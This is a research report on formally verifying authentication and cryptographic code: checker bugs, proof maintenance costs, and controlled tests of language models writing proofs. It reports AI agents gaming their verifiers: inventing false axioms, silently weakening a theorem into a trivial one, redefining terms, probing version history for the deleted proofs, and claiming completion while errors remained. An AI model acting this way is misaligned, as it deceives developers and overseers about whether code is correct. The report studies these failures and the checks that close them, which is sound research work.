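*Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, by Regehr and Livinskii, describes a search for cases where Alive2 wrongly accepts a change to a function. Alive2 compares two versions of a function, usually from before and after compiler optimization, and tries to prove that the change is correct. Engineers working on LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang and the Rust compiler, rely on it. To test Alive2, the researchers needed pairs of functions they knew to be different. LLVM's mistakes are too rare to supply many such pairs, so they created their own.

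They modified a program that generates random C and C++ functions so that it also made a small change to each one. Then they compiled and ran both versions, kept only the pairs that gave different results, and used Alive2 to compare them. Any pair that Alive2 accepted would reveal a bug.

Minotaur, a tool that looks for faster ways to carry out each step of a program, gave the researchers another chance to catch mistakes in Alive2. It tries huge numbers of candidates, nearly all of them wrong, and relies on Alive2 to reject the wrong ones. If Alive2 accepted one of these, the optimized program could misbehave. The researchers regularly use Minotaur to compile large open-source programs and then run those programs' tests, so they were likely to notice.

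By September 2024 the two methods had found, in the researchers' words, "Not much!" This is reassuring about the parts of Alive2 that the methods test. Regehr suspected that any remaining bugs would be in features neither method tests well, such as LLVM's function attributes.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple repeated calculation. Lean accepted the invalid proof because of a bug in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of certain type definitions, which made it possible to prove a contradiction and therefore any statement. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

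Lean's usual front end catches the faulty definition, so exploiting the bug requires sending the definition directly to the kernel. A person writing an honest proof is unlikely to do that, but an AI system that keeps trying until the checker accepts something is more likely to. The danger for authentication code is that a broken signature check could have an apparently valid proof, and a reviewer who trusts the checker would have no reason to read that proof.

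An older version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, also accepted the Collatz file because of an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week before the kernel bug became known. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, concludes from this that independent checkers still help, since the false proof needed two separate bugs, but that users must keep both Lean and the checker up to date. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, points out that proof assistants including Isabelle have had similar bugs, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. The Collatz file was nearly such a case, because an up-to-date nanoda should have rejected it.

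A fault outside the kernel can also make a false proof look real. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in Lean's function for extracting part of a string. The security firm Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 for code review. It made Lean display its usual marks of success beside a meaningless proof a few lines long, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

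By October, Lean's developers were shipping four extra kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) says Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof assumes a standard form of set theory is consistent, and it is not fully independent of Lean's official kernel, which checked it. Breitner then used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so running both kernels helps protect against such bugs. De Moura expects any remaining errors to be mostly in Lean's compiler and runtime, where the zlib fuzzing had found its buffer overflow.

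## The cost of writing and maintaining proofs

Some of the errors in libcrux's proofs remained because nobody had finished the proofs, or because the build skipped the slow ones. Both happened largely because of the time and effort that proofs take. A team has to write each proof, then do more work on it whenever something it depends on changes. A few well-known projects have carefully documented the effort of writing proofs. Records of the maintenance effort are harder to find, although it matters a great deal for authentication code, which often needs a patch at short notice.

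### Two classic projects

In 2009 the seL4 team proved, in the proof assistant Isabelle, that the kernel's C code does what an abstract specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of C and 435 lines of C per person-year. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, so the proof took about nine times as much work.

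Nine of the 20 person-years went into tools, libraries and general frameworks, and 11 into seL4 itself. The team expected that building and verifying a similar kernel with the same methods would take eight person-years, six of them for proof. A standard formula estimated four person-years for building such a kernel conventionally, so by these estimates verification would only double the effort.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof in Rocq (formerly Coq) that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source program requires. The 2006 version, which covered the compiler's back end, took one person-year and about 35,000 lines of Coq. The often-repeated figure that the proof is eight times as long as the compiler comes from this version.

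These ratios depend heavily on what one counts. CompCert's "eight" divides the whole Coq development, including the compiler, by the compiler's 4,378 lines of Coq. Excluding the compiler from the numerator gives seven, and counting only proof scripts gives four. For seL4, Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, notes that the proof covers only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, which raises the ratio to 27. Counting only the 165,000 lines in the two main stages of the proof lowers it to 22. The group also puts the total effort at 25 person-years, because it includes design, documentation and implementation.

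### Lines of proof and effort

Lines of proof are a poor measure of effort, as CompCert's later history shows. The last row comes from *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011).

| Version of CompCert | Lines of Coq | Person-years so far | Lines per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, back end | 35,000 | 1 | 35,000 |
| 2009, back end | 37,000 | 2 | 18,500 |
| 2009, with the C front end | 42,000 | 3 | 14,000 |
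| 2011 | 50,000 | 4 | 12,500 |

Between the first two rows, the back end grew by only 2,000 lines but took another person-year. Part of that work replaced existing proofs. The 2006 theorem covered only programs that eventually stop, and the 2009 theorem also covers programs that run forever. The pass that assigns values to the processor's registers had mixed several jobs, and the developers split it up. The old pass and its proof took 8,500 lines and the separate pieces took about 6,100, so measuring progress in lines would count this improvement as a loss.

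Some lines of proof also take more effort to write than others. The first stage of seL4's proof showed that a detailed design matched the abstract specification, and took 110,000 lines and eight person-years. The second stage showed that the C code matched the design, and took 55,000 lines and less than three person-years. On average, each line in the first stage therefore took at least a third more effort.

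Most of the effort in the first stage went into invariants, which are conditions that hold before and after every operation. The team proved more than 150 of them. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so adding either one creates more to prove. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large Isabelle projects which suggests that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement. If that is right, a statement twice as long needs a proof four times as long, and a ratio measured on one small function is a bad guide to a whole login system.

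Language models also complicate maintenance because they tend to write long proofs. *KVerus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write Verus proofs for the memory-management code of Asterinas, an operating-system kernel written in Rust. For one set of invariants, the system wrote more than 100 lines, and a human expert later proved the same invariants in 34. The longer proof is just as valid, but maintainers have about three times as much to read and repair.

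### What breaks a proof

A proof can stop passing even when the program is still correct. Suppose a team has proved that the toy function `verify` accepts exactly the correct tags.

Proofs most often break because the code changes. A proof script typically contains steps such as "replace `verify` by its definition, then consider the case where the lengths differ". If a developer moves the comparison into a helper function, `verify` behaves as before and the theorem is still true. But replacing `verify` by its definition now produces a call to the helper instead of the comparison, so the next step fails. The repair may be as small as adding the helper's name to the script. A deeper change takes more thought. For example, if `verify` starts to process long messages in pieces, the proof needs a new invariant that describes the state between pieces.

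The specification can also change. If the team decides that `verify` must refuse all tags after 2²⁴ failed checks, the old theorem describes the wrong behavior. The team has to change the statement, the code and the proof, and then check every proof about a function that calls `verify`. Verification itself causes many such changes. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed design. About half of these changes related to bugs, and the rest made the proof easier.

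A new version of a tool can break a proof even when the program hasn't changed. In August 2025, for example, a release of Verus began to require explicit arguments that certain code terminates, and existing proofs without them failed. Liu and colleagues report that the developers of the Asterinas code had to update it to match Verus eight times in six months. Changes to the underlying solver can also break proofs. According to *Sundance* (2026), when Verus moved from version 4.12.5 of the SMT solver Z3 to version 4.16.0, proofs broke in its standard library, its tests and six other projects.

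The most frustrating failures occur when a solver can no longer prove a goal that it used to prove. A proof about `verify` might use the fact that the tag and the MAC have the same byte at every position i below 32. To use such a fact, the solver usually picks particular values of i based on expressions already in the problem. Each choice can create new expressions that lead to more choices, so verifiers limit how far the chain may go. The solver answers "unknown" if it tries too few values and runs out of time if it tries too many, and in both cases the developer sees a failed proof of a true theorem.

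Trivial changes can make a proof fail. *Sundance* gives renaming a variable as an example. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) traces one cause to how Z3 measured the length of these chains, which could depend on the order in which the solver explored the branches of a proof. A different order could put a necessary choice beyond the limit. A correction in Z3 5.0 reduced failures of this kind by 94% on a collection of proofs known to be unstable, but users have to upgrade the solver to get it, which may break other proofs. *Sundance* proposes a small solver that each verifier could control and update at its own pace.

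Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, found significant instability in all three areas of software they studied, and more of it in problems that took the solver longer. They suggest restructuring problems to run faster, which should also make them more stable. An SMT solver will probably be more stable on an authentication routine split into short, separately proved functions than on one long function that parses a message and checks its tag.

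### Upkeep in practice

The seL4 team published an unusually frank account of what changes cost after the first proof:

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Cost of proving it again |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimizations | Small | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A system call that combines existing ones | One day to design and write | Under one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the existing design code changed, 37% more added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
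| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About one person-year |

The last row, on reply capabilities, is the most instructive. A reply capability is a single-use permission to answer a message, which the kernel creates and deletes as messages arrive. The old proof relied on the kernel creating and deleting capabilities only under strict conditions, and the team now had to prove those conditions for many new paths through the code. Some were false, so the team changed invariants and re-proved them for the whole kernel. This small feature took 17% as much effort as the original proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* connects this with a 1979 critique by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who wrote that "the discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification".

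The proofs for Amazon's s2n, an open-source implementation of TLS, needed little manual upkeep. After earlier attempts had demanded too much from developers, Amazon and Galois wanted proofs that would keep working as the code changed from day to day. They verified HMAC, a random-number generator and the order of messages in the TLS handshake. Since November 2016, the project's servers have rerun these proofs on every proposed change, alongside the ordinary tests. In about a year the proofs ran 956 times and needed manual updates only three times, and each update was finished before the code review was.

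The method explains much of this. The proofs compare the result of each C function with a specification, and a solver does the reasoning in between, so the scripts rarely mention what happens inside a function. A developer can rewrite the body of the HMAC code without touching the proof. Adding an argument to a function requires an edit, usually a minor one. The team also separated the parts that change often from those that rarely do. A proof in Coq shows that HMAC, as the standard defines it, resists an attacker who lacks the key. The standard has had one update since 2002, which did not change the function's behavior, so the team reruns that proof only if the high-level specification changes.

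Because of SAW's limits on loops, the team checked HMAC for six hash functions, three key lengths and six message lengths, which takes about ten minutes. The team chose the lengths to reach every branch, but the checks don't prove the code correct for every message. Many of the 956 runs also involved changes to unrelated code, so the three updates don't show how often a change to the verified code disturbs a proof. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Dodds, Launchbury and Magill regard proofs that rerun automatically as necessary for adoption in production. In interviews for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), 12 of 29 practitioners raised proof maintenance as an open issue, and 11 had used continuous integration, which reruns checks automatically after each change. Only four said they considered maintainability while writing a proof.

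The first cost of a proof is therefore much better measured than its yearly upkeep:

| Project | First cost | Recorded upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 20 person-years | Cost of individual changes, but not how many occur in a year |
| CompCert | 1 person-year for the 2006 back end | Moving the back end to another processor family took about three weeks; later totals mix repairs with new features |
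| s2n | 3 months each for HMAC and the random-number generator, 8 for the handshake | Three manual updates in about a year, but not the hours they took |
| Asterinas memory management | Not stated | Eight updates for new Verus versions in six months, but not the hours |

Estimating yearly maintenance requires both the number of repairs and the labor each one takes, and none of these projects recorded both. The common claim that upkeep makes verification impractical rests mostly on seL4, a kernel to which researchers were still adding major features, while the claim that upkeep is manageable rests mostly on s2n, where the proofs covered small, stable functions. HMAC is much closer to the s2n case, but a company's login rules may change as often as its products do.

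### Repair by AI systems

If language models can repair proofs with little effort, it matters less that proofs break often. Research on this is recent, and most of it measures something close to repair rather than repair itself.

*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) tests how easily proofs break when a program is rewritten without changing its behavior. Mandiga and Li moved code into a helper function, swapped the two sides of an addition, or reversed a condition in small Lean programs. Lean confirmed that each of the 458 new versions was equivalent to the original. The researchers then ran the old proofs, unedited, against the new versions.

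Proofs by people survived 48% of the rewrites on average, but only 4% of those that moved code into a helper. Proofs by three specialized language models survived 13 to 27% of the helper rewrites. On the programs that had both kinds of proof, the models' overall survival rate was 16 to 20 percentage points higher. This doesn't show that models' proofs survive rewrites better in general. The people had written theirs only to check the benchmark, and 45 of the 46 human proofs began by unfolding the function's definition, an approach that tends to break when code moves into a new helper. The programs with human proofs also had a median length of only one line.

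Mandiga and Li took the proofs that had failed when code moved and applied the same edit to each, changing a single name without using AI. This fixed 51 of 54 human-written proofs and 58 of 85 model-written ones. Repairing a broken proof in this setting often takes a few seconds, so counting breakages would overstate the upkeep.

Two other studies asked AI systems to produce proofs after something had changed. Liu and colleagues tested KVerus on 313 small tasks under three Verus releases from March to August 2025. It solved 254, 217 and 251 tasks, from the oldest release to the newest. AutoVerus, an earlier system using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, solved 234, 187 and 178. KVerus looks up the current Verus documentation as it works, while AutoVerus relies on fixed examples, which go out of date. The experiment shows that an AI system can keep up with a changing tool, but it doesn't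 measure how well one repairs old proofs, because both systems wrote every proof from scratch.

*VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) tests whether an old proof helps AI agents verify an updated function. Agents worked on each of 12 updates to functions from Python libraries four times, twice with the old proof and twice without. A trial succeeded if the agent proved that the new version was correct and compatible with the old one. Agents succeeded in 14 of 24 trials with the old proofs and 10 of 24 without. The whole difference came from one component, where they succeeded in all four trials with the old proofs and none of the four without. On the other five components, they succeeded in 10 of 20 trials either way, so the paper does not conclude that reusing proofs helps in general.

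The most realistic evidence comes from a single case. In *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, Wang (2026) used OpenAI's Codex on a verified garbage collector, a program that reclaims memory no longer in use. This collector sorts objects by age and can clean up the young ones without scanning the old ones. Its original proof assumed that no old object ever points to a young one, which became false when the developers decided to let programs modify objects after creating them. The new collector keeps a list of every pointer from an old object to a young one.

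Codex suggested the replacement invariant, that every pointer from an old object to a young one is on the list, and wrote its first formal definition. Wang judged it correct and accepted it. Codex then repaired the proofs, and Rocq accepted the main theorem, but a later audit found that the old assumption was still among the conditions on the C code. That condition excluded exactly the programs the new feature was for, so Codex and Wang removed it.

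The danger in Wang's case also applies to authentication code, though that case involves none. Someone repairing a broken proof about `verify` can add the assumption that every tag is 32 bytes long, and the checker will pass the proof even for the faulty version that accepts an empty tag. Reviewers can skip the repaired steps, but they need to compare the theorem, its assumptions and the definitions with the old ones. These are much shorter than the proof, so the review is feasible even under time pressure.

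### The day a flaw becomes public

Suppose a researcher announces a way to bypass a login check, and attackers will have it by the next morning. The effect on the proof depends on where the flaw is.

Often no proof covers the faulty code, as with 12 of the 16 faults that Symbolic Software reported in Cryspen's code. The existing proofs will then still pass after the developers patch the flaw, unless the patch changes something the proofs refer to. The proofs therefore don't delay the patch, but they don't help the developers judge it either.

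Flaws are rarer in proved code than in unproved code, but they take longer to deal with. The seL4 team observed that once a kernel has a proof, it no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs, which are a common kind of change. If proved code turns out to be insecure, the fault is in the trusted base, often in the specification. When the specification is wrong, developers have to correct it, change the code, repair the proof and look for other proofs that relied on the old version. The HACL* developers have done this twice.

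Neither the seL4 nor the s2n project reported how long a proof took to catch up with an emergency patch, but their ordinary changes give some idea of the delay. seL4's simple system call took a day to write and up to a week to prove. A team can accept that for a new feature but hardly for a flaw that attackers already know about. The s2n proof repairs were faster and finished while the code was still under review.

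When the proof lags behind the patch, the team will normally release the patch first, because a proof of the vulnerable version doesn't protect users. The patched function then has no valid proof, and the team should tell users so until it does. The greater risk is that the team never updates the proof. The s2n team worried that developers who face too many proof updates will switch the checks off or ignore them.

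A proof that keeps up with the code is especially useful in an emergency, because rerunning it should expose a patch that is too narrow, like OpenSSL's June repair of `EVP_Cipher`. But the proof has to exist beforehand. The HMAC proof in s2n took three months of engineering, and even if AI systems now write proofs far faster, it is hard to agree on a specification on the day a vulnerability is disclosed.

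A team handling an urgent patch wants to keep the verifier and solver versions it already uses, so that any proof failure comes from the patch and not from a tool update. Liu and colleagues recommend pinning versions this way for experiments, and rerunning all proofs after each upgrade. But a pinned checker also keeps bugs that later versions fix, such as the Lean kernel bug fixed in July 2026.

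## Controlled tests of language models writing proofs

The HMAC proof in s2n took three months, and few teams can spend that long on every function that checks a login. Several groups have tested how much of this work a language model can do. In most of their tests, people supply the statement to be proved and the model must produce a proof that a checker accepts. A computer can score these tests without a human judge, although reliable scoring has turned out to be harder than expected.

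### Propose, check, revise

In nearly all these systems, the model proposes a proof, the checker returns errors, and the model revises the proof until the checker accepts it or the budget runs out. An attempt counts as a success only if the checker accepts the proof.

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) describe a simple system called Aria in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. They removed the proofs from existing Rocq libraries, kept the theorem statements, and asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, to write new proofs. Rocq checks each attempt one step at a time. If a step fails, Aria gives the model the line number, the error message and the goal left to prove. The model can try again up to 30 times, with its earlier attempts still in view. Aria also stops any step that runs longer than 300 seconds, because some of Rocq's search commands never finish.

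The remaining goal shows the model what is missing. For the faulty `verify`, that goal would be to prove that an empty tag equals the MAC. If the model saw only "proof failed", it could not tell whether it had misspelled a name or attempted something impossible.

Failed attempts take time and money but do no other harm, because a proof that passes on the thirtieth try is as valid as one that passes on the first.

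Passing the checker is not enough, because the model can edit the file being checked. If it deletes the theorem or replaces it with an easier one, the file may still pass. Aria therefore checks that the original theorem is still in the file and unchanged. It also rejects new axioms, new imports and the command `Admitted`, which makes Rocq accept a theorem without a proof. The researchers blocked access to the network and the version history, where the model could have found the deleted proofs.

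With these restrictions, Aria proved every theorem it attempted:

| Library | Theorems | Proved on the first attempt | Most retries for one theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs | 4,257 | 79% | 28 |
| RustBelt's proofs about Rust's standard library | 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang, on regular languages | 318 | 76% | 6 or fewer |
| Part of Iris not yet available in Lean | 72 | 90% | 1 |

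Earlier systems had proved only about one in eight of the reglang theorems. Kan and colleagues conclude that a general coding agent does better when it chooses its own approach than when designers impose a proof strategy. But the model improved along with the method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. In a separate test on 40 theorems with short proofs, Opus 4.7 and an open model, Kimi K2.6, both proved all 40 with the same setup, though Kimi K2.6 took about seven times as long. On theorems whose proofs ran beyond about 50 lines, Kimi K2.6 often failed even after 30 retries, while Opus 4.7 succeeded. The model therefore seems to matter a great deal, regardless of the setup around it.

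### CryptoProver

The theorems and lemmas in Aria's tests were already stated, but in a real library someone also has to decide which lemmas to prove. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) had an AI system, CryptoProver, choose the lemmas as well as prove them. They tested it on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for arithmetic on the elliptic curve Curve25519, which Signal uses. Signature checks depend on this kind of arithmetic, though the library does not itself decide whether a signature is genuine. Other developers had already verified the library with Verus, so the researchers had a finished proof for comparison.

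The verified library has three layers. The top layer contains the API contracts of the public functions. The bottom layer is a trusted library of definitions and arithmetic facts, including some axioms. The middle layer contains the internal specifications, which state what each helper function or lemma guarantees, and the proofs that connect the layers. People supplied the top and bottom layers, and CryptoProver had to write the middle layer without changing the executable code.

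The fixed contracts guard against the risk that an AI system will write trivial specifications. Verus proves each public contract from the specifications beneath it, so if those are too weak, the proof fails. If an internal specification is false, no valid proof of it exists. The model wrote a false one during the main run and corrected it after a machine-checked counterexample exposed the mistake.

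With the model Claude Fable 5, CryptoProver finished in 11.4 hours at a recorded cost of $467. A fresh installation of Verus then checked the whole library and reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors. The finished proof relied on 48 axioms, all of which were in the trusted library from the start. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, also completed the task, but took 62.3 hours and cost $857.

For comparison, the researchers gave Fable 5 the same task in Claude Code without CryptoProver's control program, search tools or checks. It stopped after 7.4 hours, at a cost of $1,117, and reported that it was done. The result still had five compiler errors and two verification errors. There may have been more, since compiler errors prevent Verus from checking the whole library. The model's last completed tests covered individual modules, and it stopped while a check of the complete library was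 still running. The sealed test environment also blocked its 38 attempts to look through the version history and five attempts to fetch material from elsewhere.

CryptoProver's other target was the chacha20 library, which implements the ChaCha20 cipher and is part of RustCrypto, a collection of cryptographic code in Rust. Nobody had verified this library before. The researchers wrote a formal version of the standard that defines the cipher, and CryptoProver, using Opus 4.8, proved that the code matches it in 15 minutes for $4.14. This was a much smaller job, with 13 verified items. The proof covers only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions that use processors' vector instructions.

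### Eleven invented axioms

CryptoProver's design came out of a failed experiment in which the researchers kept all of curve25519-dalek's specifications, removed the proofs, and asked an early version of the system to fill the 1,178 gaps. After 52 hours and $1,452, the AI agent reported that 97.1% of the library's verification conditions had passed.

A manual audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented. Ten of the axioms were false for some inputs, and the other was true but unproved. Another five proofs worked in their own modules but broke proofs elsewhere.

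Only sixteen of more than a thousand proofs were bad, but a single false axiom can undermine other proofs. One of the invented axioms stated that every string of bytes is the compressed form of every point on the curve. Applied to one point and two different strings, it implies that the strings are equal. That contradiction would let the agent prove even a broken function correct.

The researchers had told the agent not to add axioms, break other modules or change the specifications. Only the ban on changing specifications had an automatic check behind it, and it was the only one of the three that held. Sun and colleagues conclude that "rules without gates are only suggestions", where a gate is a check that the surrounding program runs itself. CryptoProver now has eight:

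| Route to a false success | Check that closes it |
|---|---|
| Leave the goal unproved | The number of unproved goals must fall in each round |
| Invent an axiom | The list of axioms may not grow |
| Weaken the statement | The statement must match, byte for byte, a copy that the agent cannot edit |
| Break another module | Verus rechecks the surrounding area and every file the agent edited |
| Tamper with the checker | The verifier's settings and the control program must stay unchanged |
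| Retrieve the original proof | The agent may not read source code from the version history |
| Edit files outside the task | Frozen files, such as the trusted library, must stay unchanged |
| Bypass the proof | The agent may not add commands that make Verus accept code without checking it |

Sun and colleagues traced the invented axioms to long sessions, in which the agent kept rereading its own growing record. In a fresh session, the same model proved correct versions of all 11 properties for $45, so it was able to do the work without inventing axioms. Session length alone may not explain the earlier cheating, because the fresh session also used new statements of the properties that tied each output to its inputs.

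The axiom check compares only names, so it would miss a change to the wording of an existing axiom, but the ban on editing frozen files covers that case. Checks on individual proofs can also miss problems that appear only when the proofs are combined. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues divided 23 lemmas among four parallel jobs. Eleven passed separately, but Verus rejected the reassembled file because some of the proofs depended on each other in a circle. The researchers therefore require a final check of the entire library, and acknowledge that a bypass they haven't thought of could still get through.

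Other groups have also found that agents cheat. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) describes agents in Rocq and Lean that sometimes tried to make the test falsely report success. Its test system recompiles each proof by itself in a clean directory and checks the assumptions the proof relies on against a list of standard axioms.

*Vero* (2026), which tests whether agents can build whole verified projects in Lean, reports subtler tricks. In one set of 53 specifications, the grader rejected 28 because the agent had settled them by running through a finite set of cases in a way that Lean's kernel doesn't check. In another trick, an agent changed the meaning of "less than" for decimal numbers throughout a project, including in specifications it had never edited. The specification of `verify` requires the tag to equal the MAC, so an agent that could redefine "equal" could change what the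 theorem means without changing its text. A check that the agent hasn't altered a theorem therefore needs to cover the definitions the theorem uses.

### Eleven hours and five months

The developers who first verified curve25519-dalek reported that it took three people five months. That figure and the 11.4 hours measure different jobs, so the ratio between them, several hundred, is not a reliable estimate of the speedup.

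The five months of work produced a complete verified library, including its contracts and specifications. CryptoProver started with the contracts, the trusted library and the vocabulary for writing specifications, so it was given part of that work. People also divided the library into targets and chose the order in which to prove them. The 11.4 hours exclude the time needed to build CryptoProver, and the $467 excludes the $1,452 spent on the earlier run.

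The figures also measure different kinds of time. Five months is a calendar period, and nobody published how many hours the three people worked. The CryptoProver figure is the running time of one successful attempt.

The researchers had also tuned their prompts and checks on this library. Its files still contained about 5,800 lines of comments from the human project, mostly headings and documentation, though three of them described proof strategies. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results may overstate how well the system would do on unfamiliar code. They expect it to save a lot of human effort but didn't measure the saving.

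The chacha20 test avoids some of these problems because that implementation had no earlier proof. However, the 15-minute figure excludes the time people spent writing and validating the formal standard.

### Security proofs, a compiler and 37 algorithms

CryptoProver proves that code computes the right function, whereas ShannonProver proves that an algorithm is hard to attack. ShannonProver proved the security of MEE-CBC and ChaCha20-Poly1305, two schemes that encrypt and authenticate messages, within hours. Its proofs are in EasyCrypt, which the Formosa project also uses.

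Ma and colleagues built it in two parts. One AI agent breaks the main theorem into lemmas, and a lemma prover tries to prove them. The prover includes an ordinary program that works out which known facts apply at each step and fills in their arguments, so the model can be used mainly for strategy. The prover also runs several agents on different branches of the proof and starts a new one when an agent gets stuck. If the prover can't prove a lemma, the first agent can restate it or split it up. About 20% of the lemmas for ChaCha20-Poly1305 needed such changes.

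The researchers then removed these features one at a time and compared results on a sample of 40 lemmas, which tests the design better than Aria's comparison with older systems does. The program that finds applicable facts hardly changed how often the model made mistakes, but it greatly reduced the cost of recovering from them. Running several branches raised the success rate on the two harder types of lemma from 67% to 90%, mostly because a second branch often finished the proof after the agent on the first had stopped running.

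ShannonProver's advantage over a bare model was smaller than the advantage seen in the CryptoProver test. ShannonProver finished the whole ChaCha20-Poly1305 proof in five hours and cost about $420. Through its ordinary command-line interface, Claude Opus 5 also finished the proof, in eight hours, but Opus 4.8 failed to. As models improve, such systems may more often speed up proofs that a bare model could finish than complete proofs that it could not. Ho and colleagues also found large differences between models in proving SymCrypt's Rust code.

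ShannonProver's most relevant result for authentication concerns CMAC, one of NIST's three approved MACs. In this test, people supplied the lemmas as well as the main theorem, 333 statements in all. Of these, 304 have accepted proofs, 299 of them written by AI. The 29 unfinished statements include the final security theorem, and some of the finished proofs depend on statements that nobody has proved in this version, so completing 91% of the statements doesn't prove that CMAC resists forgery. The original human proof took three person-months, some of it spent repairing the argument on paper.

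All of these systems ran with little human help once started, but two other projects kept a person involved. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Zoe Paraskevopoulou used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to prove one stage of the CertiCoq compiler correct. The stage rewrites a program so that every intermediate result has a name. Experts had spent several months proving a closely related stage, and the model used their 5,300-line proof as a template. The model wrote about 7,800 lines of Rocq in roughly 96 hours.

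The template seems to have been essential, since the model had first tried to complete an abandoned proof of about 1,200 lines and had kept repeating itself without making progress. Its tools were also more limited than Aria's. Claude Code could compile the file but could not see the remaining goal at each step, so many repairs took several slow rounds. A person gave guidance throughout and fixed two commands by hand, but nobody recorded how many hours this took.

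The model also weakened a theorem without flagging the change. The original theorem covered programs that run forever, and required the compiled program to use at least as many steps as the source program before a step limit stopped it. This requirement is false for this stage, because the compiled program can take fewer steps. The model removed it and gave the compiled program a limit of zero steps, which any program exceeds, so the new statement was trivially true. Paraskevopoulou noticed the change only when proving the top-level theorem that relied on this one. The final theorem covers programs that finish.

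*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) describes a workflow designed to prevent such changes. In ten steps, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 wrote Dafny code and proofs for published algorithms, mostly from graph theory. A person reviewed the algorithm and its contract at the beginning, and the system then locked the contract and every definition it uses, so that redefining a term could not change what a theorem means.

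The workflow also tests claims before the model tries to prove them. A program runs the algorithm on random inputs and looks for cases where a proposed loop invariant is false. It also slightly alters the intermediate states to check whether the invariant is strong enough to carry the proof from one pass of the loop to the next. In seven cases that kept failing after other remedies had run out, this testing showed that the statement itself was false. The tests prove nothing, but they are an example of using bug finding to help with proof.

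By November 2026 the workflow had verified 37 algorithms, with more than 74,000 lines of Dafny, and one more was unfinished. Nineteen were verified within about a day of their first recorded specification, and the slowest took 123 days. Wesselink and colleagues found that the mathematics was often easier than getting the solver to handle the proofs. In one algorithm, hiding definitions until a lemma needed them eliminated 36 timeouts and cut the solver's work by 93%. They did not compare the workflow with people doing the same work, and calendar days are only a rough guide to effort.

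### Proofs the models may have seen

A model that has read a proof during training may be able to reproduce it, so a high score could partly reflect memory. Blocking the network or the version history doesn't address this. The risk varies among the tests:

| Test | What was public beforehand |
|---|---|
| Aria on reglang and Iris | The original Rocq proofs |
| Aria on the 72 Lean theorems | No Lean proofs, but Rocq proofs of corresponding theorems |
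| CryptoProver on curve25519-dalek | The human Verus proof |
| CryptoProver on chacha20 | Proofs of other ChaCha20 implementations |
| ShannonProver on ChaCha20-Poly1305 and MEE-CBC | Proofs distributed with EasyCrypt |
| ShannonProver on CMAC | A published paper, but not the proof scripts |
| The CertiCoq stage | The related proof that served as a template |
| The Dafny algorithms | The algorithms, and earlier proofs of some of them |

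Kan and colleagues argue that Aria did not rely on memory, because its longer proofs differ from the originals. That difference rules out word-for-word copying, but a model could remember the idea of a proof and write it differently. The same is possible for CryptoProver, which wrote 196 proof functions. Of these, 88 share a name and file with one of the 235 in the human version. Some shared names are expected, because the code that CryptoProver could not change already referred to missing lemmas by name. Its proofs were also about half as long as the human ones.

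The stronger evidence comes from statements and algorithms that no public proof had covered. When the researchers removed every proof from curve25519-dalek and ran the finished system on all 1,433 gaps, it filled all but three. The human version had left eight gaps open, including those three, so the system proved five statements that the human version had not. Wesselink and colleagues know of no earlier machine-checked proof for two of their algorithms, though they chose well-known algorithms that were probably described in the models' training data.

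Some benchmark designers check how much their problems overlap with public code that models may have trained on. *VeriContest* (2026) collects programming-contest problems with specifications and proofs in Verus, and compares them with a large collection of public Rust code. None of its 1,006 specifications or proofs shares more than half of its text with that collection, counted in runs of ten words or symbols. Models trained after the benchmark became public could still have seen its proofs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that by October 2026 AI agents had proved every theorem in the benchmark in Lean, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. There were no earlier Lean versions for the models to have memorized, though the public Verus proofs might have helped them. The paper leaves open how much of this success will carry over to customers'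 code, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

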